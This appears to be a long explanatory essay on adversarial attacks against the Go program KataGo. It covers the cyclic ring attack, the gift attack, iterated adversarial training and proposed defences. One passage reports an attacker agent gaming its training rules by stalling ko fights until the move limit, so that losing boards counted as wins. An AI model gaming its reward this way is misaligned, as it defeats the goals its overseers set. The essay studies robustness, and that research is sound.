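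In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play that George Brown proposed in 1951, each new player is the best reply to the average of all earlier players. In the disc game, the average of the first $n$ players then lies $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the centre, and the best opponent's payoff against it is also $1/\sqrt{n}$. That payoff is 0.1 after 100 players and 0.01 after 10,000. The average also converges to unexploitable play in any two-player game with finitely many strategies where one side's gain is the other's loss.

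Real training meets none of the conditions for fictitious play, which needs the best reply among all possible players, an average over the whole history, and as many rounds as necessary. Each step of KataGo's training moves the network only slightly towards what its own search found, so the new version differs little from the old one, whereas the best reply to the KataGo of 2022 would have done at least as well against it as the cyclic-adversary did. KataGo also plays its current self, not an average of its past versions.

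Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating $f$, and the result of $v$ against $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Plain self-play is sound when the game is transitive, because a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. Whether it is sound for Go therefore depends on how cyclic Go is.

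### How cyclic is Go?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their proof, each player begins by placing stones only on its own half of the board. The order in which a player fills its 180 points works as an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and the other plays to lose. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through every player.

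Czarnecki and colleagues compared real games to a spinning top whose width represents how much cycling (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) there is at each skill level. It comes to a point at the bottom, where players try to lose, is widest among mediocre players, and narrows again towards the best players, where self-play should be safe.

They called this a hypothesis and tested it on nine games. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of a tree search, added some that tried to lose, and played them all against each other. The spinning top appeared, but they tested Go only on a 3×3 board, and even there the strongest players formed small cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in over 10,000 recorded games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycling was strongest in the middle of the rating scale.

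Neither sample would include a player trained to beat one particular opponent. The cyclic-adversary is such a player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. In the simplest version of the theory, players fall into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. The members of a cycle must then share a layer, so KataGo would be in the same layer as amateurs.

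Czarnecki and colleagues don't claim that real games are this tidy. Their looser version ranks whole groups of players, so it allows for a weak specialist but guarantees nothing about a single program. They warned that a learning algorithm might find very weak players that happen to meet its training goal, citing the exploits that people found in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. Their theory explains why self-play produces strong players, but it gives little reason to expect those players to be robust.

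### Positions that neither copy creates

The theory also doesn't explain why this particular weakness survived. KataGo attacks a ring only if its network rates the attack as promising. In self-play, both sides use the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so the attacker plays elsewhere. The defender neglects the ring and usually wins anyway, and the value output then trains on another game in which the side with the ring won.

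Self-play might produce very little evidence that large rings can be captured, as a rough calculation shows. By Wu's estimate of how rare large, unsafe rings are, at most about 57,000 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games would contain one. If capturing a neglected ring takes four attacking moves, and a copy of KataGo would play each of them one time in ten (an invented figure), only about six of those games would show a ring being captured. A network that rated such rings as 99.99% safe would be accurate for its own games, even though an opponent who found the right moves could capture them.

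Tseng and colleagues suspect that these gaps are a general problem with self-play. Playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program in a local equilibrium, where it keeps a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on ring-shaped groups.

Board games also produce rare positions by their nature. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted how often AlphaZero-style programs reached each position while learning Connect Four and Pentago. The counts followed a power law, in which a few positions come up constantly and most hardly ever. Random play gives a similar pattern, since the number of possible positions multiplies with every move. Most rare positions do no harm, because they resemble common ones and the network's usual evaluation still applies. Problems arise when a rare position looks familiar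 but needs a different evaluation.

The hand-built board with the columns of black stones, where KataGo loses 40% of its games as the side that should win, is an extreme case of a position that doesn't come up. Wang and colleagues compare it to a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a program must walk along the edge of a cliff and a single wrong step is fatal. If Black had to find ten exact replies and missed each with a probability of 5%, it would lose 40% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. (Again, the 5% and the ten replies are invented.)

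Unlike with the ring, White punishes Black's mistakes here, even though it is a copy of the same program. A program that often trained from this position would therefore play many games in which those mistakes lose. Ordinary self-play doesn't reach the position, because both sides would have to play very strangely to get there.

### Ladders and other known failures

Wang and colleagues also list weaknesses that people had already noticed in Go programs, drawing largely on conversations with Wu.

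The best-known gap is ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned late. Programs of many designs misread them, mostly early in training, early in the game and with little search, but the mistakes still occur with thousands of visits per move. Ladders can be hard to search, even though their moves are forced, because the stones that decide them may be dozens of moves away. KataGo's network gets the answer from hand-written code that reads ladders.

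Programs also occasionally fail to detect that a very large group is one move from capture. Wang and colleagues know of cases of this in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would have judged correctly. The adversary's earlier trap, the large group with few liberties, exploited much the same weakness, usually without a ring.

Programs misplay some complicated openings, such as the Flying Dagger family of corner sequences. KataGo needed extra training on these variations, and other programs still play some of them badly. Programs also have no specific answer to Mirror Go, because they don't normally train against an opponent who copies every move.

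These failures have different causes. A program seldom meets an opponent that copies its moves. But ladders, or the threat of them, come up all the time in ordinary games, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason programs struggle with ladders.

### Nim, where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct result of most Go positions, which makes it hard to measure what a network has understood. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) therefore trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, where a formula gives the right move. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

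The formula is to write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. A player who faces a total of zero loses against perfect play, and a player who faces any other total can make it zero in one move. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The total is 1001, or 9, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

Each column of this sum depends only on whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, a property called parity. Parity is hard for networks to learn because changing a single counter can reverse the answer. Hiding even a small part of the position also removes all information about who is winning, whereas seeing half of a Go board still gives a fair idea.

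Zhou and Riis tested a small recurrent network, which reads the heaps one counter at a time, on three sizes of the game.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Winner predicted correctly | Policy's best move | Rating against its own earlier versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | much better than random | rises quickly |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | smaller advantage over random | rises more slowly |
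| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing | close to random | levels off after about 420 rounds |

The seven-heap program's rating rose for hundreds of rounds while its network learned almost nothing about who was winning. As in the disc game, a program's ability to beat earlier versions of itself was a poor measure of progress.

Search didn't always correct the policy's mistakes. In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the right move only about nine times. It had correctly found that taking eight loses, so one accurate evaluation of the right move would have led it to explore that move further. The value output must therefore have misjudged the position after the right move too. In a six-heap position where the policy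 gave only 47.4% to the wrong move it rated highest, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations. KataGo's search has the same difficulty with a ring of stones when the policy and the value output are both wrong.

Researchers ran two control experiments to find the cause. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the rest of the five-heap training the same. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their policy was right about twice as often as the network's. Self-play had therefore produced enough information to learn better moves than the network learned. But the network predicted the winner at least as well as the tables did.

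The other control used a version of Nim in which players may take only from their own heaps. The best move is always to take one counter, and the same network learned this within ten rounds. This shows that the training loop works, but it is weak evidence that parity was the obstacle, because a game with the same best move in every position is easier in every way.

Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't test every network design and setting or prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. Nim is also a more extreme case than Go, because counting liberties isn't all-or-nothing the way parity is.

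A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds the right move in every position that can arise. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, because an even number of single counters then remains. A program can memorise this move and be a champion without being able to tell odd from even. KataGo is neither a champion nor an expert by these definitions, because the cyclic-adversary beats it starting from an empty board, although it looks like a champion that isn't an expert.

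Zhou and Riis found milder failures of this kind in chess. They gave Leela Chess Zero a pawn ending that works like a small game of Nim. Its policy gave a losing move 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but its value output was right and the search corrected the choice almost immediately. In another position, from a game between Leela and the chess program Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's search hadn't found the mate after more than a million positions, while a conventional chess search would have found it almost instantly. Zhou and Riis picked these positions by hand, so they don't show how often Leela makes such errors.

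### Rarity, opponents or shortcuts

The evidence is consistent with three explanations. The training games may contain too few examples of the concept, the program may not have faced opponents that played differently from it, or the network may have learned a shortcut that fits its training positions but is not the real rule.

Rarity explains well why the pass-adversary's trick works, since the adversary's much smaller network learned to judge those endings once it trained on them. But rarity doesn't explain why programs learn ladders so late, or why the Nim network did worse than a table trained the same way. Tseng and colleagues also found that Go programs still fail to represent rings properly after training on many examples of them.

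The lack of varied opponents explains Mirror Go and why a winning plan against rings could go unused for tens of millions of games. It can't be the whole cause, since the copy of KataGo does punish mistakes on the hand-built board, and a misread ladder usually hurts the player within a few moves. The tables in the Nim experiment also learned from one opponent, although that game was tiny. A direct test would train two Go programs with equal computation, one against itself and one against a varied population, and then attack both. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods of that kind but didn't try them.

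The best evidence for shortcuts comes from the pairs of boards that differ by one stone. Both boards are unusual, so a liberty count that fails on loops explains the sharp change in evaluation when the loop closes better than rarity alone does. The transformer made a similar error, so the shortcut doesn't require a convolutional network.

| Failure | Common in self-play? | Would a copy punish it? | Likely main cause |
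| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing too early | no | rarely | rarity |
| Hand-built board | no | yes | rarity |
| Ladders | yes | yes | hard for the network to learn |
| Mirror Go | no | no | no such opponent |
| Rings | no | rarely | a shortcut that self-play seldom tests |
| Nim with five heaps | yes | yes | hard for the network to learn |

The entries are judgements from the evidence above, since nobody has run all these tests on the same program. For rings, the explanations combine. The shortcut determines which positions the network gets wrong, and because both copies use it, their games seldom expose the error. A new opponent would supply the missing examples, but the network could then learn another shortcut that also fits them.

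### In what sense are these concepts human?

Ladders and liberty counting seem simple to people because people can state them as procedures that work on groups of any size and on unfamiliar shapes. A network has no such procedure and instead uses whatever method happened to fit its training games.

Liberties are part of the rules of Go, and KataGo's code applies the capture rule exactly whenever it removes stones from the board. The network, however, must predict a capture many moves ahead without playing it out. People have short procedures for this that any player could use, human or not, so the concepts aren't specific to humans in the way that a fashion for certain openings is.

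People rarely discover these procedures by trial and error either. Beginners learn how a ladder works from someone else, and few people who play Nim would think of the binary addition method that the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. A rule can be easy to state but very hard to find from game results, which are all that a program has to learn from when it learns purely through self-play.

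## Does adversarial training close the gap?

Ordinary self-play gives KataGo almost no games in which a large ring dies. Adversarial training adds such examples by training a program on attacks, or on positions from attacks, until it learns to resist them. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later tried a more intensive version. Both defences stopped the original cyclic-adversary but failed against newly trained attackers, most of which still won by capturing rings.

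### What a robust program would have to do

No program plays perfect Go, so every program will lose to some conceivable opponent. Tseng and colleagues therefore set three more modest standards.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not step in for a few moves and reliably get a much better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, because someone without hindsight would not know that the program was about to blunder. The person must then find the better move consistently and on purpose. A beginner's habit of capturing stones that are already dead doesn't count, even though it sometimes saves a ring by accident.

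The standard also has to specify which opponents count. Otherwise no program would pass, because you could imagine an all-powerful opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as a person takes over. For Go, Tseng and colleagues consider opponents that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of compute.

Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against the program without searching more than it does. Researchers can only find an upper limit, since an untried method may need less compute. For a 50% win rate, the compute used to train the program is always an upper limit, because repeating that training produces an equal player. An attacker who could read the program's parameters could copy it instead, which takes no training compute.

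The undefended KataGo does badly by this measure, because training the cyclic-adversary took an estimated 10% as much compute as training KataGo. The earlier figure was 14%, but Tseng and colleagues raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute to 21,681 V100 GPU-days, partly because the volunteers' games used deeper searches.

The remaining standard is inference-compute robustness, the comparison from the section on search. A program meets it if extra visits help it about as much against an attacker as against a fixed copy of itself.

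### KataGo's ring positions

KataGo already learned about rare positions by starting about 14% of its self-play games from a collection of unusual positions instead of the usual opening, and this has corrected some narrow weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer without this collection. It misplayed the Flying Dagger, the opening on which KataGo had needed extra training, and lost to the 4-dan professional Ryan Li. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid that sequence and lost.

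In December 2022 David Wu added handwritten positions resembling the cyclic-adversary's games to KataGo's self-play training. At first they made up 0.08% of the self-play games. Online players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo still plays against itself in these games, but they start with the ring already on the board. The capture is then probably close enough for the search to find, so the value output finally gets examples in which the side with the ring loses. The cyclic-adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but later networks stopped losing to it.

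As with the transformer, the real test is an adaptive attack, in which the adversary is trained again against the defended program. Wang and colleagues ran the first such attack on KataGo's May 2023 network, and their retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 and May 2024 networks.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Attacker's additional training (V100 GPU-days) | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
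| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | not stated |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% |

All three attackers use 600 visits per move. The 2023 attacker continues the training of the original cyclic-adversary, and each of the later two starts from the 2023 attacker. The networks they beat are extremely strong in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network overtakes the best human at 64 visits, so 65,536 visits is about a thousand times what it needs to be superhuman.

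The team trained the attacker for the December network, named continuous-adversary, against successive KataGo versions as the developers released them. It builds almost the same shape inside every ring, whereas the original adversary's shapes vary. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on rings left KataGo with fewer weak points, so the attacker had to rely on a narrow one.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker to KataGo's training. By May the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, faster than the first time. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker further against the May 2024 network, producing big-adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. At the paper's conversion rates, this additional training would take about three weeks on eight Nvidia A6000 cards. Big-adversary's win rate was still rising when the team stopped the run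 because games against deep searches had come to need a lot of compute.

The rising win rates in the table don't mean that ring training made KataGo worse, since the attackers differ too. The big-adversary also beats the December 2023 network, and at 65,536 visits it wins more often than the attacker trained for that network (35% versus 27%). Its variant of the attack therefore already worked before February 2024, and the new positions did not stop it. The continuous-adversary seems to have taken longer to train because its curriculum was slow and it happened to settle on a shape that was hard to improve.

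### The gift attack

The team also looked for an attack that didn't use rings. They trained an early version of the cyclic-adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, against the December 2023 network for another 1,697 GPU-days. This gift-adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, and its total training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's. It wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

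The trick depends on a rule called superko. In an ordinary ko, a player would repeat the position by immediately taking back a single stone. Superko rules also forbid longer sequences that repeat a position. Positional superko, the version that matters here, bans any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

Suppose KataGo plays White and three points lie in a row, with a white stone on the middle one and the outer two empty. White adds a stone on the left point, leaving the pair with one liberty, on the right. Black plays there and captures both stones. White would normally play in the middle again and capture Black's new stone, and players call this exchange "sending two, returning one." But the board would then look exactly as it did before White's first move, so positional superko forbids the recapture. (A variant called situational superko also considers whose turn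 it is. It would allow the move, since White was to play before and Black would be to play now.)

The gift-adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that White needs that recapture to keep a nearby black group dead. Without it, the group comes back to life and White loses. White could have avoided this by playing the right-hand point, which safely connects the stones. Offering the two stones wouldn't have helped White even without superko, and FAR AI describes the gift as inexplicable.

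In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggested that the network generalises too broadly from harmless cases. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in nearly all Go positions, and the shape comes up fairly often in real games, usually after a different order of moves, when the exchange is harmless. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. KataGo does receive an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but the forbidden recapture comes two moves after the gift, so it is not yet marked when White has to decide.

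The gift mistake, like the ring mistake, comes from a rule of thumb that fails only in rare cases. But the gift mistake loses KataGo the game within two or three moves, whereas a ring may not be captured until much later. Search therefore corrects the gift mistake more easily, and the gift-adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo makes more than 1,024 visits. Training on new positions also stopped this attacker, which won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

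Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift-adversary's positions, but the gift-adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. A trained attacker can be too specialised to exploit another network that has the same weakness.

The team also had to stop this attacker from exploiting the training rules. It learned to prolong ko fights until a game reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. A position that would lose if played out might then count as a win. At one point, 59% of the training games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalising them more than any real loss removed them.

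### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on people to supply the positions, and only a tiny share of KataGo's games use them. Tseng and colleagues tested whether training on a larger share of adversarial games would work without hand-picked positions. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, starting with the original June 2022 network and the cyclic-adversary.

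In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. In earlier tests, KataGo often became much weaker when self-play supplied 80% of the training data or less, and it learned to resist the attack more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more. The team aimed for about 90%. Self-play's share of the data is larger than its 82% share of the games because KataGo can learn from both sides' moves in self-play, but only from its own moves when it plays the attacker.

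| Round | Defence cost (V100 GPU-days) | Attack cost (V100 GPU-days) | KataGo's deepest search in attack training (visits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

With adversarial training, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against every attacker it trained on. It rarely reached 100%, and it still lost often when it searched very little. It also continued to beat attackers from earlier rounds, partly because its training data still included games against them.

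The ninth attacker trained against the finished program, which received no further training afterwards. The attacker won 59% of its games against the program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. Its training, including that of the original cyclic-adversary, used 26% as much compute as the defended program's. It also won 36% of its games against KataGo's own December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it, so the two defences had evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

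The defence also made KataGo a little weaker. At 4,096 visits, the defended program rated 107 Elo points below the original network and lost 66% of their games. It remained far stronger than any human, but the result suggests that training heavily on attacks affects ordinary play.

KataGo also got less attack training than nine rounds would suggest. In rounds 5, 6 and 8 the attackers improved slowly and never got good at beating KataGo when it searched more than a few dozen visits, so the next version of KataGo trained against a weak opponent. The team says it isn't clear whether those rounds taught KataGo anything useful.

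The continuous-adversary provides a rough check on this, since it was trained against KataGo's own networks and not the defended versions. The defended versions resisted it better and better until round 4, then stopped improving. Training against some ring attacks evidently helped KataGo resist one it had not trained against. We can't tell from this whether the improvement stopped because adversarial training had reached its limit or because the later attackers were weak. An experiment with a strong attacker in every round might settle this, but it would take much more compute.

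### Two fresh attackers

A defence should also hold against attackers it was not trained on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against the final program, without using the attackers or KataGo versions from the earlier rounds.

The atari-adversary continued from the same early, pre-ring version that had led to the gift attack, so it could have found a different attack, but it found rings again. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, and its training took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. After only 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of games against KataGo at 256 visits. The original adversary took longer to reach that level against the undefended program.

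Its attack uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two empty points, the owner plays on the other. The project's web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo makes its first bamboo joint by move 24 and others at moves 28 and 52, and has a large ring by move 102. The atari-adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari, and then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo makes the usual connecting reply, which leaves the ring with a single liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move. It should have captured one of the stones in atari instead.

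Training for the stall-adversary started from the finished cyclic-adversary and took only 211 more GPU-days to reach a 91% win rate at 512 visits. The stall-adversary begins each game by passing several times. When it passes as Black, KataGo could pass in reply and win because of komi, but a setting prevents this. The team expects that without the setting, training would have found another ring attack.

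Both attackers usually lost when KataGo searched more deeply. When it used 4,096 visits, the atari-adversary won 4% of its games and the stall-adversary 5%. Their wins when KataGo used 512 visits didn't just come from searching slightly more than it did, since the stall-adversary did equally well with only 64 visits. But the attacks were shallow enough for KataGo to find the danger with a moderately deep search.

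The ninth attacker's 42% at 65,536 visits shows that iterated training had not made KataGo robust at high search. The atari-adversary's 4% may mean that it needed more training. Its progress had levelled off, but the original cyclic-adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly began winning against deep searches. Tseng and colleagues found that an attacker's starting point and the order of its opponents affect the outcome in ways they couldn't predict. An attacker that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps.

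This makes it hard to interpret the result when an attacker takes a lot of compute to train. If a team fails to build an attacker, the program may be robust, or the team may have started in the wrong place.

### How people handle the new attacks

All the defended programs clearly fail Tseng and colleagues' own standard of human robustness. An amateur could defend against each of these attacks almost every time. To stop the ring variants shown in the paper, the player only has to capture the stones inside the ring in time, and those stones have few liberties and no way to escape. The player can defend against the gift attack by keeping the two stones, and against the atari-adversary by not using up the ring's own liberties.

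Over the nine rounds, the attacker changed the size and position of the ring, and especially the stones inside it. Round 2 produced a very large inside group, rounds 4 to 6 a small one near the edge of the attacker's own territory, rounds 7 and 8 a group with one to three kos, and round 9 a tiny diamond. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but KataGo could beat the eighth attacker and lose to the ninth.

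Kellin Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks by hand, as he had with the original one, and the results varied widely.

| Attack he copied | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gift | December 2023 network, 1 visit | success, fairly easy |
| Gift | December 2023 network, 256 and 512 visits | several attempts, all failed |
| Continuous-adversary's ring | December 2023 network, 512 visits | success after more than 20 attempts |
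| Big-adversary's ring | December 2023 network, 4,096 visits | success on the third attempt |

He explains that the gift attack has conflicting requirements. If there are valuable moves elsewhere on the board, KataGo plays one of them instead of offering the stones. If there aren't, its search concentrates on the local fight and finds the danger. A trained attacker can balance these requirements more precisely than a person can. A ring attack only requires KataGo to search too little around the ring, and the attacker can always put the danger more moves ahead.

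To imitate the continuous-adversary, Pelrine had to make several exact shapes, and most of his attempts failed even when he got the shapes right. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring also had another natural purpose, which may have led KataGo to search elsewhere. KataGo made the same critical mistake at 4,096 visits.

Copying the big-adversary mainly meant making the ring large and keeping KataGo from connecting the ring to its other stones, so a human expert could still carry out the attack after KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year. These attempts came from one player who knew what he was looking for, so they don't show how often an ordinary strong amateur would succeed.

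### Why each fix covers so little

In the same discussion, Wu listed some of the ways in which fights around a ring can differ:

- The ring can be large or small, and its stones solidly or loosely connected.
- It can have no eye, a small eye or a big one, and eyes of four points or more follow different tactics.
- The stones inside can be dead, alive or unsettled.
- The ring may be racing against a group outside it as well.
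- Some liberties may depend on a ko, or on the attacker first making a preparatory move.
- There may even be a ring inside the ring.

Wu names about ten such features. If each had only two forms, there would be over a thousand combinations, and some have many more forms than that. An attacker needs only one combination that works, and after finding it, its training gives it little reason to look for others. Wu therefore advises against reading much into which variant an attacker settles on.

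Capturing races in ordinary Go are just as varied, but KataGo handles most of them well because they come up constantly in self-play. Too little of that skill transfers to rings, so each kind of ring seems to need its own examples.

Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* describes another case in which the usual rules fail for a loop. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, so its owner will eventually have to fill it in. But a ring can live with two eyes that are both false by this rule, because the stones around each eye are also connected through the rest of the ring. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

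In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282, so finding an attack took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist it, or about 15 times counting only the eight attackers that KataGo then trained against. Wu's method also seems to need little compute. KataGo's training used about 10,400 GPU-days between the last network without ring positions and the network of December 2023. If 0.3% of that went into games that started from rings, the defence took about 30 GPU-days, plus the work of collecting the positions. The continuous adversary's additional training took 1,098 GPU-days.

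A ratio like this seems to favour the defender because it leaves out the work of finding attacks. The defender can't train against an attack that nobody has found, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker.

One round of attack and defence took about 600 GPU-days. As a crude estimate, if each round fixed one of a thousand kinds of ring, fixing all of them would take 600,000 GPU-days, about 14 times the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The real figure could be much lower, since the early rounds also helped against an attacker that KataGo had not faced. It could also be higher, because the thousand kinds are a guess and the gift attack shows that rings aren't the only weakness.

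### Populations and other proposals

Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways to improve defenses, but tested none of them. One is to reduce the computation needed to find attacks. In latent adversarial training, researchers disturb the network's internal activations instead of searching for a real input that fools it, and train the network to give the right answer anyway. In Go, this could avoid weeks of training an attacker, but only if the disturbances resemble the errors that real positions cause.

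Another approach is to replace the single opponent with a population. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps every player it has trained. It plays them all against each other, finds the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit within that group, trains a new player to beat that mixture, and adds the new player to the group.

In the disc game from the previous section, plain self-play cycled through the same four players forever. PSRO can produce those four as well, but it then looks for the best mixture of them. Each of the four loses to one of the others, so no single player is safe. Any mixture that none of the four can exploit, such as an equal share of each, has an average position at the centre, (0, 0). The result of a disc game depends only on that average position, so no player can gain anything against the mixture. Four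 players are enough here, whereas fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.1 after 100.

In Go, each new player added to the population could take as much compute to train as the cyclic adversary did, and nobody knows how many players would be needed. The nine-round experiment resembles a simplified version of PSRO, because KataGo's training data kept the games against all earlier attackers. But KataGo only played new games against the latest attacker, and the population was narrow because each attacker was trained from the one before.

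DeepMind used a larger population for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. The training league included players trained only to exploit the main ones. This is close to running victim-play during training, except that the main players keep learning in response. AlphaStar reached the top level of human play, but we can't infer from that how exploitable it was, just as we couldn't from KataGo's strength.

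Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested the idea more directly in 2022, in two simple simulated environments. Attackers needed more training to beat programs that had trained against a population of opponents, and more still when the population was larger. That supports the approach but leaves open whether it works in a game as complex as Go, where adding one opponent takes hundreds of GPU-days.

Other methods try to reach unexploitable play without a population. DeepMind's DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, temporarily changes the rewards to penalise a player for moving too far from a reference strategy. This stops the strategies from cycling. Once they settle, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. Tseng and colleagues point out that the game tree of Stratego is $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go, so Go's size alone doesn't rule the method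 out. A related family of algorithms, counterfactual regret minimisation, produced programs that beat professional poker players.

But these methods are designed to stop strategies from cycling, and KataGo's problem with rings may also have another cause. If a network's way of counting liberties fails on loops, an equilibrium method that uses a similar network could make the same mistake. Training would fix the mistake only if the method's opponents found and exploited it.

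The last proposal is to let the program keep learning from its games. Every attack in this research assumes the victim has stopped learning, so the adversary can win the same way thousands of times. A program that kept learning could learn to stop an attack after losing to it. This could be quick, since most of the defence phases took under 40 GPU-days. Continual learning would limit how often an attack works, but it wouldn't prevent the first loss, because anyone with a copy of the program can train an attacker in private before using it in a real game.

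### The networks of 2026

KataGo's developers have in effect been updating it in this way, more slowly, since December 2022. Players and researchers find misjudged rings, the developers add them to training, and a later network gets them right. In an undated interview with Go Magic, his most detailed account of the result, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved," because some specific combination of a large enough ring and other features will still make the network fail.

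KataGo's release notes for the versions from July 2024 to May 2026, collected in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list no change aimed at rings. This is weak evidence about the networks, because the developers publish them separately from the program, and ring positions reach the networks through the training games.

A version released in October 2025 added an experimental feature for blind spots in general. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo discovers a move it had missed, it stores the discovery and becomes far more likely to find the move from earlier positions. This should help people who review their games, including games with rings. It wouldn't help much in a live game, where KataGo often discovers the danger only after making a mistake it can't take back. The feature is also off by default.

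The networks themselves have changed more. In May 2024 KataGo moved to a larger convolutional design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to adapt their software. The May 2026 version could train transformers but not yet play with them, so the transformer networks that AI Sensei uses must be newer. A transformer trained only on its own games was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, but the new networks come from a program that has trained on ring positions for more than three years.

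The newest KataGo network in any published attack seems to be from May 2024, and nobody has shown whether the strongest current network is still vulnerable. The old attackers would probably do badly against it, as each did once KataGo had trained on its positions. A new attacker would probably succeed at least at moderate search, since every published attempt to train one against a defended KataGo found a winning attack, and Wu expects failures to remain. It is much harder to guess how deep a search it could beat. Finding out might take no more compute than the big-adversary's 293 GPU-days, though the attack software would also have to be connected to the new networks.

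## Does human knowledge close the gap, and what does it cost?

People can explain to a novice in a few words how to survive the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues took this as a reason to expect that a superhuman program could learn the defence too. But KataGo can't be taught in words, and human knowledge can enter a Go program only indirectly. Programmers can calculate features of the board and feed them to the network, choose the positions it trains on, train it on records of human games, or penalise it for moves that people wouldn't play. These methods have fixed some weaknesses and left others, and they differ in how much they limit the program's strength and its ability to find new moves.

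### Hand-coded inputs

KataGo's network receives the board as a stack of grids, each with one yes-or-no value per point. Wu's published design has 18 grids, plus ten numbers for the rules, komi and recent passes. Eight of the grids show the board, the stones and the last five moves. Ordinary code calculates the other ten grids.

| Calculated input | Grids | What it shows about a ring under attack |
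| --- | --- | --- |
| Stones in a group with exactly one, two or three liberties | 3 | nothing until the ring is down to three liberties |
| Stones that a ladder would capture, now and in the two previous turns | 3 | nothing, unless the attacker can capture by constant atari |
| Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder | 1 | nothing |
| Moves that ko or superko forbids | 1 | nothing, unless a ko is involved |
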